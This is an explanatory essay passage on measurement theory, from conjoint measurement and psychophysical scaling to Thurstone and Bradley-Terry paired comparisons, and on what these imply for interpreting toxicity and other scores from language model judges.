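The psychologist Norman Anderson developed a more practical method, functional measurement, which uses people's numerical ratings instead of only their order. The researcher combines each adverb with each adjective, collects a mean rating for each combination, and plots one line per adjective across the adverbs. If the effects of the two factors add, and the ratings are a linear transformation of the attribute, the lines must be parallel.

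In the first set of scores above, "foolish" scores 0, 3 and 8 with the three adverbs and "idiotic" scores 6, 9 and 14, so the gap is always 6. If readers reported the square root of the toxicity they perceived, the gap would shrink from 2.45 to 1.27 to 0.91, and the lines would converge. Parallel lines therefore support two claims together, that the factors add and that the response scale is linear. If the lines are not parallel, we cannot tell from the plot alone which claim is false.

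In his best-known test, from 1962, Anderson asked people how much they would like someone with systematic combinations of traits such as "level-headed", "ungrateful" or "humorless". The plotted ratings formed nearly parallel lines. This was surprising because many psychologists expected a trait's meaning to change with the traits around it. If "bold" meant courageous in a kind person and menacing in a cruel one, its effect on the ratings should have depended on the other traits.

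Anderson later concluded that people average traits rather than add them, since a mildly good trait can lower the rating of a person whose other traits are all excellent. Parallel lines can't show which rule people use when every description has the same number of traits and the traits' weights stay fixed. The difference would matter for toxicity, because adding a mild insult to a vicious comment makes it worse under an additive rule but may make it milder under an averaging rule.

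The lines would also be parallel if people multiplied the two factors and then responded with the logarithm of the result, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. The additive interpretation therefore assumes that two such errors are unlikely to cancel out. That assumption is more plausible when parallel lines appear for many different pairs of factors.

### Adverbs as multipliers

Adverbs may multiply the psychological value of the adjectives they modify. Cliff (1955), in *The Relation of Adverb-Adjective Word Combinations to Their Components*, proposed this for certain adverbs and found support in an earlier researcher's data. In a larger test, Cliff (1959), in *Adverbs as Multipliers*, had students rate how favourable or unfavourable phrases were, crossing nine adverbs with fifteen adjectives that ranged from words like "evil" to words like "admirable". He converted the ratings to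 scale values and found that one multiplier per adverb described the phrases well. With the adjective alone counted as 1, the multiplier was about 0.54 for "slightly", 1.25 for "very" and 1.45 for "extremely".

With these multipliers, the lines in a factorial plot spread apart. Two adjectives with values of −1 and −3 are 1.08 apart after "slightly" and 2.90 apart after "extremely". The lines cross at the neutral point because "extremely good" is better than "good" while "extremely bad" is worse than "bad". Independence therefore fails if a design mixes praise with insults, but it can hold for insults alone, where taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition.

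Conjoint measurement alone does not determine which intervals are equal. Luce and Narens (1983) describe the additive and multiplicative representations as equally satisfactory, although physicists normally use the multiplicative one. Both put the texts in the same order, but the intervals between them differ. Additive scores of 1, 2 and 3 might correspond to multiplicative scores of 2, 4 and 8, so switching from one representation to the other can change which model has the higher average, just as taking square roots can.

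The mass of a solid block depends on its volume and its material. Physicists could describe this dependence equally well by adding the logarithms of volume and density, but they multiply volume by density because the resulting scale also agrees with what happens when people join two volumes of the same material. Toxicity has no obvious counterpart to joining. A researcher who wants to average toxicity scores therefore has to justify addition separately, for example by showing that the additive scores have a linear relationship with some consequence of the texts.

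Linguists still disagree about what intensifying adverbs contribute. In one account that Nouwen discusses, the adverb adds some amount to the threshold for using the adjective, so "terribly tall" means taller than that raised threshold. In another, the adverb has no meaning of its own, and listeners infer a higher degree because the speaker made the effort to say more. Nouwen rejects the second account, arguing that an adverb's strength follows from its original meaning. "Terribly" and "horribly" suggest a higher degree than "pretty" and "fairly" because people tend to dislike extremes.

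Some adverbs also fail the basic condition of independence. *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017) reports that "certainly" raises the positive sentiment of "important" by about 0.21 points but lowers that of "hope" by about 0.31. If this reversal is more than noise, no rescaling can remove it. "Certainly hope" may express doubt about whether the hoped-for thing will happen, rather than a stronger hope.

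Language models can handle adverbs in yet another way. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) told Claude Haiku 4.5 to increase an allocation of working time, using ten words for the size of the increase, from "slightly" to "drastically". When the starting allocation was close to 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, the weaker and stronger words led to allocations about 0.40 apart. From a start of 0.50 the gap was 0.05, and from 0.75 all ten words led to the same median allocation of 0.80. Under an additive rule, words of different strengths must lead to different allocations from every starting point, so no order-preserving transformation could make these results additive. The upper limit of 1 is an obvious explanation, and a toxicity score that stops at 1 could compress the differences between strong insults in the same way.

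### Tests on real data

Few psychologists adopted conjoint measurement, and in 1992 Cliff called it a "revolution that never happened". Heene (2013), in *Additive conjoint measurement and the resistance toward falsifiability in psychology*, complains that psychologists routinely fit models that assume attributes are quantitative without first testing the axioms of conjoint measurement, and that psychological data rarely satisfy those axioms.

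Perline, Wright and Wainer (1979), in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, tested the conditions for an additive rule on two sets of data. One covered 490 people released on parole in the United States, with nine yes-or-no items such as whether a person had finished school or had a record of steady work. The other came from an intelligence test taken by 1,094 Danish military recruits. For each data set, the researchers grouped people by total score and tabulated the share of each group that passed each item or set of items. An additive rule would combine the group's level with the item's easiness. They then checked every three-by-three table they could form from three groups and three items.

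| | Parole data | Danish recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Three-by-three tables | 4,704 | 10,010 |
| Tables where the premises held | 2,916 | 5,586 |
| Violations of double cancellation | 690 (24%) | 625 (11%) |

These counts are for the direction in which independence does not automatically imply double cancellation. For comparison, Perline and colleagues cite an earlier study of loudness in two ears that found violation rates between 0.2% and 2.6%. They conclude that an additive rule describes the parole data poorly and the recruits' data better. They had no significance test, so they could not say whether 11% was too high.

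One benchmark is the violation rate expected by chance. Once the order of the rows and columns is fixed, there are 42 ways to rank nine texts in a three-by-three table without ties while respecting independence. Double cancellation rules out only six of them, so a ranking picked at random from the 42 would not violate it 86% of the time. In 20 of the 42, the premises of double cancellation don't hold, so those rankings don't test it. Among the other 22, the violation rate is 27%. The parole data, at 24%, did hardly better. The comparison is rough, since those data also violated independence, but it makes the recruits' 11% look better.

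Error can also produce violations when an additive rule is true. Suppose the two texts in each of the three comparisons are equally toxic, and small errors decide which one appears more toxic. The conclusion will then fail in half the cases where the premises appear to hold. The parole data were prone to such errors because the lowest-scoring group had only 15 people. In a group that small, if the true pass rate on an item is 50%, the standard error of the observed rate is 13 percentage points.

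The violations are also not independent of each other. Each cell of the parole table belongs to 588 of the 4,704 smaller tables, so one share distorted by chance could cause many of them. Later researchers, including George Karabatsos in 2001 and Ben Domingue in 2014, dealt with error by estimating the underlying probabilities under the constraint that they satisfy the axioms. They could then test whether the observed shares were further from these estimates than sampling error would explain.

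Some psychologists think the axioms are simply too strict for human responses, which always contain error. Heene replies that if abilities really are quantities, the data should satisfy the cancellation axioms once researchers have controlled the error. He is right that error is a reason for better experiments, not for skipping the test. (Whether fitting a Rasch model to the data amounts to such a test is a separate dispute.)

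### An experiment on toxicity ratings

Nobody appears to have published a test of double cancellation on ratings of language model outputs. *Rating the Raters* (2026), a study of language models as raters of hateful comments, comes closest. It found strong interactions between raters and questions, meaning that some raters were unusually severe on particular questions. But these interactions are on the logit scale, and conjoint measurement depends on whether any order-preserving transformation would remove them. The study's factors were also the rater and the question, not two features of a text.

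The missing experiment would be cheap to run. A researcher could cross five adjectives with five adverbs in an otherwise fixed sentence, which makes 25 texts and 300 pairs. The adverbs should express little besides degree, which rules out "disappointingly", for example, because it also expresses an attitude. For each pair, 100 people would say which text is more toxic or call it a tie, and a language model judge would answer the same question many times with the texts in both orders. Since each person would see only some of the pairs, the results would show the group's order, which can satisfy the axioms even when the individual members' orders don't. A smaller number of people should therefore each judge all 300 pairs.

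The researcher would first check independence, then double cancellation in all 100 three-by-three tables. To allow for error, they would fit the best additive scores, simulate new judgments from them with the same number of raters, and count the violations. An observed violation rate well above the simulated one would be evidence against any additive rule for these texts. If the observed rate were no higher, the researcher would then solve the inequalities to find how much the scores could still vary.

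A harder test could use a second set of texts that keeps the adjectives but replaces the adverbs with another factor, such as how many people the insult is aimed at. If the adjectives have real intervals, their spacing should stay the same. *Category Scales* describes a similar check on the perceived strength of electric shocks. People compared shocks with three sets of labels, one numerical and two verbal. In a conjoint analysis, each person's shock scale was essentially the same for all three sets.

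The researcher could then plot the 0-to-1 scores of a classifier or automated judge against the additive scores. A straight line would support treating the 0-to-1 scores as an interval scale for this kind of insult, assuming the factors add. Human judgments are essential here because an automated judge could produce an additive order by reacting to individual words. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found that models that used only the surface form of texts reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public data sets. They recommend testing judges with minimal edits, some of which change the quality in question and some of which don't. The experiment could include both kinds, such as a stronger adverb and a harmless change of punctuation.

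For helpfulness, a researcher could compare answers that combine different numbers of errors and omissions. Independence might fail if one serious error makes an answer useless, because further omissions would make no difference. For formality, the factors could be an email's greeting and vocabulary. "Dear Professor" should make any email more formal than "yo", but it might read as a joke before a paragraph of slang.

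## Asking raters for numbers directly

Comparing 25 insults in all 300 pairs, with 100 people judging each pair, takes 30,000 judgments. Most researchers score language model outputs by asking raters to put a number on each text, which takes far fewer judgments. Psychologists have long asked people to rate things this way, mostly lights, sounds and weights, where they could check the answers against a physical measurement. People's numbers were orderly, but different ways of asking produced scales with different intervals.

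### Fechner's law

Fechner based his best-known law on people's ability to tell two stimuli apart, which is a simpler task than giving numbers. The physiologist Ernst Weber had found that the smallest noticeable increase in a weight is roughly a constant fraction of that weight. If the fraction is a tenth, someone holding 100 grams first notices an increase at 110 grams, and someone holding 110 grams first notices one at 121 grams. After n such steps, the weight is 100 × 1.1ⁿ grams.

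Fechner assumed that every just-noticeable difference adds the same amount of sensation. On this assumption the strength of a sensation is proportional to the number of steps it takes to reach it, and the number of steps is a logarithm:

sensation = c × log(S / S₀)

Here S is the physical intensity, S₀ is the weakest intensity the observer can detect, and c sets the unit. Going from 100 to 200 grams takes about seven steps, and so does going from 1,000 to 2,000, so equal ratios of weight give equal differences in heaviness.

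Fechner's law depends on the assumption that all just-noticeable differences feel equally large. Weber's result does not support this assumption, because it concerns which differences people notice, not how large those differences feel. A just-noticeable change in a whisper could feel smaller than a just-noticeable change in a shout.

### Magnitude estimation

Stevens thought they were unequal. His own method, magnitude estimation, was to ask people for the numbers. The experimenter presents a reference tone and gives it a number, say 100, or lets the listener choose one. If another tone sounds twice as loud, the listener should call it 200, and if it sounds half as loud, 50. In *On the psychophysical law* (1957), Stevens argued that such estimates follow a power law:

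sensation = k × Sⁿ

The exponent n depends on the kind of stimulus. *Representative Exponents Stevens' Power Law*, a table of published results, lists 0.33 for the brightness of a small disc of light in the dark. Doubling the light therefore multiplies the perceived brightness by 2^0.33, or 1.26, and making the disc look twice as bright takes about eight times as much light. For the length of a line the exponent is 1.0, so a line twice as long looks twice as long. For muscle force it is 1.7, so doubling the force makes it feel more than three times as great.

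An exponent depends on the physical scale as well as on the observer. The table gives 0.67 for loudness, whereas Keller (2003), in *A Psychophysical Law for Linguistic Judgments*, quotes 0.3 from Stevens. The two differ mostly because the first is for sound pressure and the second for sound energy. Energy grows with the square of pressure, so an exponent of 0.67 for pressure is equivalent to about 0.33 for energy, and the lower figure doesn't mean that listeners compressed their answers more.

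Under Fechner's law, equal ratios of intensity produce equal differences in sensation, but under Stevens's law they produce equal ratios of sensation, so the two laws disagree about intervals. If the just-noticeable difference in light is a tenth of its intensity and the exponent in Stevens's law is 0.33, each noticeable step raises brightness by about 3.2%. The step is therefore 0.32 units at a brightness of 10 and 3.2 units at a brightness of 100.

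Stevens thought this growth was a fact about attributes such as loudness and brightness, which he called prothetic. For pitch, which he called metathetic, the noticeable steps came out roughly equal. But he measured the size of the steps with magnitude estimates, so his case against Fechner holds only if people's numbers are proportional to their sensations.

The power law also has weaknesses as a description of the numbers. Keller mentions complaints that it can fit almost any steadily rising curve within measurement error, and that it may be an artefact of averaging over people. According to *What are we estimating* (2016), the fitted exponent seems to depend on the range of stimuli in the experiment and on where the reference stimulus falls within that range.

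### Category ratings against magnitude estimates

Most people who rate text choose from a few categories, such as 1 to 5. When listeners rate the same tones both in categories and by magnitude estimation, the two methods usually put the tones in the same order. But a plot of the category ratings against the magnitude estimates is a curve, steep for faint tones and flatter for loud ones. If both scales were linear in loudness, the plot would be a straight line, so at least one of them must have the wrong intervals.

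Stevens blamed the category ratings. Hagerty and Birnbaum (1978) treat both kinds of answer as outputs of a judgment process that could bend the numbers:

category rating = J_C(s)
magnitude estimate = J_M(s)

In these equations, s is the subjective value of the stimulus, and J_C and J_M are order-preserving functions that need not be linear. The curve in the plot shows only how J_C and J_M differ. It would look the same if J_C were straight and J_M bent upwards, if J_M were straight and J_C bent downwards, or if both were bent.

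The psychologist Warren Torgerson suggested in 1961 that people perceive only one relation between two stimuli, whether an experimenter asks for a ratio or a difference. Suppose four tones have loudnesses of 1, 2, 8 and 10. The ratio of 2 to 1 is larger than the ratio of 10 to 8, but the difference is smaller. Listeners who could judge both relations would rank these pairs in opposite orders under the two instructions. When Michael Birnbaum and others ran such experiments, participants mostly ranked the pairs in the same order under both.

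If Torgerson was right, people asked for ratios may be judging differences and then choosing numbers that sound like ratios. Category ratings could then be close to linear, while magnitude estimates would grow exponentially with loudness, which would explain the curve. But the order of the pairs fits equally well with people judging ratios throughout, because taking logarithms turns ratios into differences. Anderson's parallel lines give category ratings somewhat better support, but only if we assume that the factors in his experiments add. Nobody has shown that either category ratings or magnitude estimates are linear in general.

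The choice between a five-point scale and magnitude estimation can change which of two language models looks more toxic, for example if each step up the scale corresponds to a doubling of the magnitude estimate.

| | Category ratings | Mean | Magnitude estimates | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's two replies | 1 and 5 | 3.0 | 10 and 160 | 85 |
| Model B's two replies | 3 and 4 | 3.5 | 40 and 80 | 60 |

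The raters and replies are the same throughout, and B is worse by one question and A by the other.

### Doubling and tripling loudness

For decades researchers assumed, with little testing, that people can judge ratios of sensations. In 1996 the mathematical psychologist Louis Narens worked out conditions that must hold if they can. One condition is commutativity. If a listener makes a tone twice as loud and then three times as loud again, the final tone should match the one they get by tripling first and then doubling. Another is multiplicativity, which requires both final tones to match the one they get by making the original tone six times as loud in a single adjustment.

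Ellermeier and Faulhammer (2000) tested both conditions on ten listeners, including themselves. Each listener heard a reference tone alternate with a second tone and pressed buttons to adjust the second until it sounded two, three, five, six or seven times as loud. Other trials started from a tone whose loudness the listener had already doubled or tripled. Listeners made each adjustment 15 times, usually from reference levels of 40 and 55 decibels.

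Commutativity held in 17 of 19 tests. One typical listener reached 86.5 decibels by one order of doubling and tripling and 86.9 by the other. Multiplicativity failed in 16 of the 17 cases that had passed the first test. When asked for a tone six times as loud, the same listener set it to only 81.9 decibels, almost 5 decibels lower. On average, listeners produced a louder tone by doubling and tripling in succession than when asked to make it seven times as loud. Errors may build up over two adjustments, but random error alone would not explain why most listeners overshot.

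On Narens's theory, these results mean that a ratio scale of loudness exists in principle, but the number words in the instructions do not match the numbers on that scale. "Six times" produces a smaller change than "twice" followed by "three times". A researcher who records the words as numbers therefore gets the wrong intervals, even if the listeners are perfectly consistent.

A listener could also pass the commutativity test without judging ratios. Asked for a sound "twice as loud", the listener might add a fixed amount of loudness, and a larger fixed amount for "three times as loud". The order of the two additions doesn't affect the total. In light of Torgerson's conjecture, Narens (2006) re-examined whether subjective intensity has a ratio scale.

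### Attitudes and crimes

When people judge opinions, no instrument measures the stimulus. In the late 1920s Louis Thurstone and Ernest Chave collected 130 statements about the church, ranging from devotion to hostility. They had 300 people sort the statements into eleven piles by how favourable each was to the church, whether or not the sorter agreed with it. The researchers described only the two end piles and the neutral middle one, and asked people to make the piles seem evenly spaced. A statement's position on the scale was the median of the piles it landed in.

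This method of equal-appearing intervals resembles Fechner's experiments with midpoints, and von Kries's doubt applies to it too. Telling sorters to space the piles evenly does not guarantee that they can. Thurstone accepted that the scale would be invalid if the sorters' own opinions affected it. In 1952 Carl Hovland and Muzafer Sherif reported that those opinions could affect it. When people with strong views sorted statements about Black Americans, they tended to put many statements in the pile furthest from their own position and few in the middle. A statement that looked neutral to one group could look hostile to another, so the groups spaced the same statements differently.

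Stevens's followers also applied magnitude estimation to social judgments. In the 1960s, the criminologists Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang asked students, police officers and juvenile court judges to give offences numbers in proportion to their seriousness. For thefts that differed only in the sum stolen, rated seriousness grew roughly as the 0.17 power of the sum, so a thief would have to steal about 60 times as much for the crime to be rated twice as serious. Category ratings of the offences rose roughly with the logarithm of the magnitude estimates, a curve much like the one psychologists had found for loudness.

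For theft, dollars provide a scale that doesn't depend on the raters. Assault has no comparable scale, so we can't plot a response curve for it. The curve for theft may be flat because raters compress their numbers, or because stealing a second million really makes a crime only slightly more serious. Seriousness and money are different attributes, so the flat curve doesn't show that people underrate large thefts.

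### Sentences

The closest well-studied task to rating a text for toxicity is rating a sentence for acceptability, or how natural it sounds to a native speaker. Linguists adopted magnitude estimation for this task in the 1990s, hoping to measure how much sentences differ in acceptability. Participants see a reference sentence with an assigned value, such as 100, and rate other sentences in proportion to it.

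Keller tried to supply the missing stimulus scale by counting broken rules. He had 34 German speakers judge sentences that broke between zero and five constraints on word order, and fitted this curve:

acceptability = 2.21 − 1.21 × (number of violations)^0.36

On this curve, the first violation lowers acceptability by 1.21 and the fifth by only about 0.17. The curve fitted better than a straight line, but Keller saw that the violations are not equally bad. Putting the verb in the wrong place lowers acceptability far more than putting a pronoun after a noun. When he gave each constraint its own weight (3.78 for the verb, 1.38 for the subject and 0.84 for the pronoun), the fit improved.

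But the weights came from the same judgments that the curve was meant to explain. Keller's weighted count depends on how bad the sentences sounded, whereas a physicist can read a light meter without asking anyone how bright the light looks. A researcher who counted insults in a comment would have the same problem. If the third insult raised the ratings less than the first, the raters might be compressing their answers, or the third insult might be milder.

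Jon Sprouse tested the ratio assumption in 2011, using techniques adapted from Narens and Luce. Ellermeier and Faulhammer's procedure does not carry over directly, because participants cannot adjust a sentence until it becomes twice as acceptable, but Narens's conditions also apply to estimates. Suppose people judge sentence B to be twice as acceptable as A, and C to be three times as acceptable as B. If they also judge D to be three times as acceptable as A, and E to be twice as acceptable as D, then E should be as acceptable as C. Sprouse found that acceptability judgments, unlike loudness judgments, did not meet this condition, which is called commutativity. Schütze and Sprouse (2011), in *Judgment Data*, summarise the result as showing that participants could not make ratio comparisons of acceptability.

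Sprouse's explanation is that acceptability may have no zero. A sound can fade to silence, but it is unclear what a sentence with no acceptability would be, and without a zero, "twice as acceptable" has no meaning. *Magnitude Estimation and the (non-)Linearity of Acceptability Judgments*, a reanalysis of roughly 20 experiments, makes the same point and also finds that people's estimates with one reference sentence did not predict their estimates with another. People also tended to rate ungrammatical sentences below the reference even when the reference was less acceptable. They seem to have used the reference partly as a border between good and bad sentences rather than as a unit.

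Schütze and Sprouse report that participants given an open-ended scale also kept returning to a small set of round numbers, such as multiples of five or ten. They conclude that people may treat the task as an ordinary rating scale with no upper limit. *Quantifying sentence acceptability measures* (Langsford, Perfors and colleagues, 2018) compared several methods on 300 sentences. Five-point ratings and scores computed from choices between random pairs gave the most stable results, and needed fewer participants than magnitude estimation. These two methods also agreed with each other, which suggests that the five-point format did not distort the ratings much. This agreement is better evidence for an interval scale than high reliability alone, because people who only choose the better of two sentences never see a number.

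Toxicity might do better than acceptability on Sprouse's test. A bus timetable plausibly has no toxicity at all, so "twice as toxic" at least has a zero to be measured from. Formality has no zero, because even the most casual message could be more casual. A blank answer is a doubtful zero for helpfulness, because an answer that misleads the user is worse than a blank one.

### Language models as observers

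Researchers have begun to run these experiments on language models. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked nine post-trained models, meaning models that developers have trained further to follow instructions, how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12 in a gamble. The models answered on a scale from −50, very unhappy, to +50, very happy. Each model took the part of 30 separate participants. (Marks and Vollberg do not take the answers as evidence that models have feelings.)

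When each outcome came in a separate prompt, every model's ratings flattened as the sums grew. The fitted exponents ran from 0.01 to 0.37. The largest sum was 60 times the smallest, and over that range an exponent of 0.01 means the rating grew by about 4%, while 0.37 means it grew about 4.5-fold. Gemini 3 Flash rated wins of £2 or less at about 38 on average and wins of £6 or more at about 50. The usual exponent for people, estimated from their choices between gambles, is about 0.88.

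The flattening depended on how the researchers asked for ratings. They tested two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, in two further conditions. When the model had its earlier ratings in context, the average exponents rose to between 0.34 and 0.56. When it rated all the outcomes together in one prompt, they rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, close to the exponent of 1 that gives a straight line. A second experiment, with gains and losses on shares, produced the same pattern.

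The ratings that models gave when they saw the whole list are not necessarily more accurate than their separate ratings. A model that sees all the sums together can space its ratings in proportion to the pounds, whatever it would otherwise say about feelings. The straight line shows that the ratings are proportional to the money, but happiness may not be. When asked to choose between a gamble and a sure sum, five of the nine models took the gamble on at least 94% of the trials where it was worth more on average, and on no more than 10% of those where it was worth less. These models evidently distinguished sums they had rated close together when rating each one separately.

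The result suggests that a judge that scores replies one at a time, which is common practice, may use most of the scale for the difference between "none" and "some". It is unknown whether toxicity scores flatten as badly. Scoring a batch of replies together might not straighten the curve, because the judge would have no column of sums to follow.

Language models do not always compress the numbers they give. Yang and Chen (2026), in *A Stevens's Power Law Check-up of GPT-5.5...*, showed GPT-5.5 a simple mark, such as a line or a square, with no legend and asked for a number. They then showed it another mark of the same kind and asked for a number on the same scale. Over 48 pairs for each kind of mark, the exponents for length, area, angle and line texture fell between 0.985 and 1.001. Those for lightness and for the number of spikes on a shape were about 0.88. People compress area, with an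 exponent of about 0.7 in the table of published results, so a model that reads a chart of squares will space them differently from a human reader.

The exponents for three colour scales were negative, between −0.75 and −0.53. On one of these scales, darker greys stood for larger values, but GPT-5.5 gave higher numbers to lighter greys. It seems to have reported the grey level, which runs from 0 for black to 255 for white. Its answers were orderly but tracked a different quantity from the one the researchers intended. A toxicity judge could make a similar mistake by, for instance, counting swear words, and this would be hard to see without an independent scale.

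Looking inside a model does not show which of its numbers to trust. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) measured the distances between a model's internal activations for different numbers, durations and lengths. In two small models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the distances matched logarithmic spacing better than even spacing in all 96 combinations of model, kind of quantity and layer. Inside these models, 10 and 20 are about as far apart as 100 and 200, as Fechner's law predicts. This may be because small numbers are much more common in text than large ones.

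This spacing did not predict the models' behaviour. Llama needed a difference of about 20% to tell two quantities apart reliably, a threshold in the human range, but Mistral showed no such pattern. Both models performed at chance when comparing durations or distances, although their activations spaced these logarithmically too. When Cacioli altered activations in the layers with the clearest logarithmic spacing, the models' comparisons of numbers changed little. Even if someone found a regular internal scale for toxicity, it would therefore be weak evidence about the intervals between a judge's stated scores.

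### What compression does to a score of 0.7

Suppose toxicity has true values from 0 to 1 and a judge reports the true value raised to a power n. For the two lower exponents in this table, a reported score of 0.7 means a true value much lower than 0.7. Both exponents lie within Marks and Vollberg's range for separate ratings.

| Exponent n | True value behind a score of 0.7 | True increase from 0.2 to 0.3 | True increase from 0.6 to 0.7 |
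|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.026 | 0.130 |
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.002 | 0.090 |

The step from 0.6 to 0.7 is five times as large as the step from 0.2 to 0.3 if the exponent is 0.37, and more than forty times as large if it is 0.2. A developer who reduces a model's average score by 0.1 could therefore have removed a lot of toxicity or almost none, depending on where on the scale the reduction occurred.

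Raising each score to the power 1/n restores the true values, but n is hard to find. Marks and Vollberg could estimate it because they knew how many pounds were at stake, and Yang and Chen could because they had drawn the lines themselves. Toxicity scores alone can't determine n, because for any n some set of true values would have produced exactly those scores. More ratings from the same judge would reduce the random error but wouldn't help find n.

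Correcting ratings with an exponent, even a well-estimated one, puts them on the stimulus scale, which may not measure the attribute of interest. Undoing the compression in people's brightness estimates gives light-meter readings and removes the information about how bright the lights looked. The correction makes sense only if the independent scale measures what the researcher wants to know. Forum moderators concerned about losing members could record how many leave after comments with each score, fit a curve from scores to departures, and average the fitted values. If they want to know how toxic the comments are, they need independent evidence of how far apart the comments are in toxicity, such as additive scores from a conjoint experiment that passed its tests.

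## Scores built from comparisons

Raters who only say which of two texts is more formal do not choose a number, so they cannot compress a scale as they might when rating from 1 to 5. A single comparison gives the order of the two texts but not the distance between them. But if 100 raters compare the same two emails, the emails are presumably closer in formality if the raters split 55 to 45 than if they split 95 to 5. Thurstone and later statisticians developed ways to measure distances from such splits.

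### From percentages to distances

In 1927 Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the fact that people are inconsistent. The same handwriting sample looks a little better on one occasion than on another. Suppose the formality that a rater perceives in text A varies normally around a typical value a, with standard deviation σ_A, and likewise for text B. The rater picks A whenever A seems more formal at that moment. The difference between the two perceptions is also normal, so:

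P(A beats B) = Φ((a − b) / √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and r is the correlation between the two perceptions. The correlation is positive if, for example, a generous mood makes both texts seem better.

This equation has too many unknowns for everyday use, so Thurstone offered simpler versions. The simplest, Case V, assumes that r is zero and that every text has the same standard deviation, which serves as the unit. The square root is then √2, and:

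a − b = √2 × z

where z is the point on the normal curve that matches the observed percentage. If A beats B 73% of the time, z is 0.61 and the texts are 0.87 units apart.

Most researchers now use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo first worked out for chess players and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered in 1952. It gives each text a positive strength s:

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

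The odds that A wins are therefore s_A / s_B. If u is the logarithm of s, then:

log odds that A beats B = u_A − u_B

The distance between two texts is thus the logit of the percentage. Andrich, in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*, gets the same formula from Case V by replacing the normal curve with the very similar logistic curve. (It is also the formula of the Rasch model, with a rater in place of one of the texts.)

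### A prediction that can fail

Suppose A beats B in 73% of comparisons, and B beats C in 73%. The odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so each gap is about 1 logit. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A and C should then be about 2 logits apart, and A should beat C with odds of 2.7 × 2.7, or about 7.3, which means 88% of the time. Case V gives 89%. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) explains that this rule of multiplying odds is enough to derive the Bradley–Terry model.

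Raters can check the prediction by comparing A with C directly. If A wins only 75% of the time, no Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce all three percentages. With 100 comparisons of each pair, the standard error of the difference between the predicted and observed percentages is about 5 points, so a shortfall of 13 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Larger sets of texts test the model more strictly. With 25 texts, only 24 adjustable differences between scores are available to fit 300 percentages.

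The prediction can fail if raters rely on different features for different pairs. They might prefer A to B for its greeting, B to C for its vocabulary, and C to A for its sentence structure. No set of scores can reproduce such a cycle, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Researchers rarely check for cycles. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) developed tests for comparisons that record the size of each win, and found substantial, previously unrecognised cycles in real data.

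A loose measure of fit cannot replace such tests. The psychologist William Revelle applied Thurstone scaling to 100 random rankings and got a nearly perfect fit. This happened because every item in random rankings beats every other about half the time, as a model predicts when it gives all items nearly the same score.

Even when the model fits well, the scores can be either additive or multiplicative, as in conjoint measurement. Strengths of 1, 2.7 and 7.4 fit the choices just as well as logits of 0, 1 and 2. Equal differences in logits mean equal choice percentages, which is a good reason to use logits if those percentages are what matters.

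### Disagreement as the unit

One logit is the difference in score at which raters choose the higher-scoring text 73% of the time, so the unit depends on how reliably these raters tell texts apart. The zero is arbitrary, because adding 10 to every score leaves the differences unchanged. Researchers usually set either the average score or the score of one reference text to zero.

If raters' perceptions fluctuate twice as much, every distance between scores halves. This only changes the unit, so it does no harm unless someone compares scores from different groups of raters. Careless raters do more damage. If they answer a third of the questions by tossing a coin, a gap of 1 logit shrinks to 0.64 and a gap of 2 logits to 1.12, so the larger gap is no longer twice the smaller one.

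A text that wins every comparison has no finite score, because raising its score always makes that record more likely. A death threat, for example, would presumably be judged more toxic than a bus timetable every time. Even if the timetable occasionally won, direct comparisons would give a very unstable estimate of the distance between them. The estimate would be 4.6 logits if the timetable won one comparison in 100, and 6.9 if it won one in 1,000. To measure the distance, a researcher needs a chain of texts in between, each close enough to its neighbours for raters to disagree sometimes.

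A distance of zero between two comments can mean either that raters can't tell them apart or that half are certain one is worse and the other half are certain of the opposite. Thurstone thought it safe to assume that judgments were normally distributed across people only if the group was not "split in some curious way", but readers are often split over political jokes.

### Whether equally noticeable differences are equal

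Fechner assumed that all just-noticeable differences are equal, and Case V similarly assumes that differences people notice equally often are equal. Thurstone showed in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* that this second assumption can be false. He imagined three handwriting samples, A, B and C, where perceptions of B vary 1.5 times as much as perceptions of A, and perceptions of C vary 1.5 times as much as perceptions of B. Judges prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time, but the gap between B and C is 1.5 times the gap between A and B. Toxicity scores could have the same problem if readers vary more in how they take sarcasm than in how they take a plain insult.

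Thurstone's fuller equation allows each text its own standard deviation. Estimating these requires at least four texts and all six comparisons between them. Thurstone's *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* (1932) describes a criterion for deciding whether data need the fuller equation.

The correlation r can distort distances even more. If two answers are identical except for one spelling mistake, a rater's impressions of them will rise and fall together, which makes the better one easy to pick. If the answers are 0.87 units apart, the better one wins 73% of the time when r is zero, but 97% of the time when r is 0.9. Under Case V, that 97% would correspond to a distance of 2.7 units, more than three times the true one.

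One reply is to define distance by discriminability. Thurstone called the psychological scale "at best an artificial construct" and defined its spacing by the spread of people's judgments. Von Kries could have accepted this as a convention, but it has a testable consequence. The distances should stay the same whichever text's spread of judgments a researcher uses to define the scale.

A developer who adopts this definition can report that a change made replies 1 logit more formal, meaning that raters pick the new version as more formal 73% of the time. This is useful if the goal is a difference that readers notice. But an increase of 1 logit in toxicity may not do the same amount of harm everywhere on the scale, and the developer would need a separate measure of harm to show that it does.

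### Ranking offensive comments four at a time

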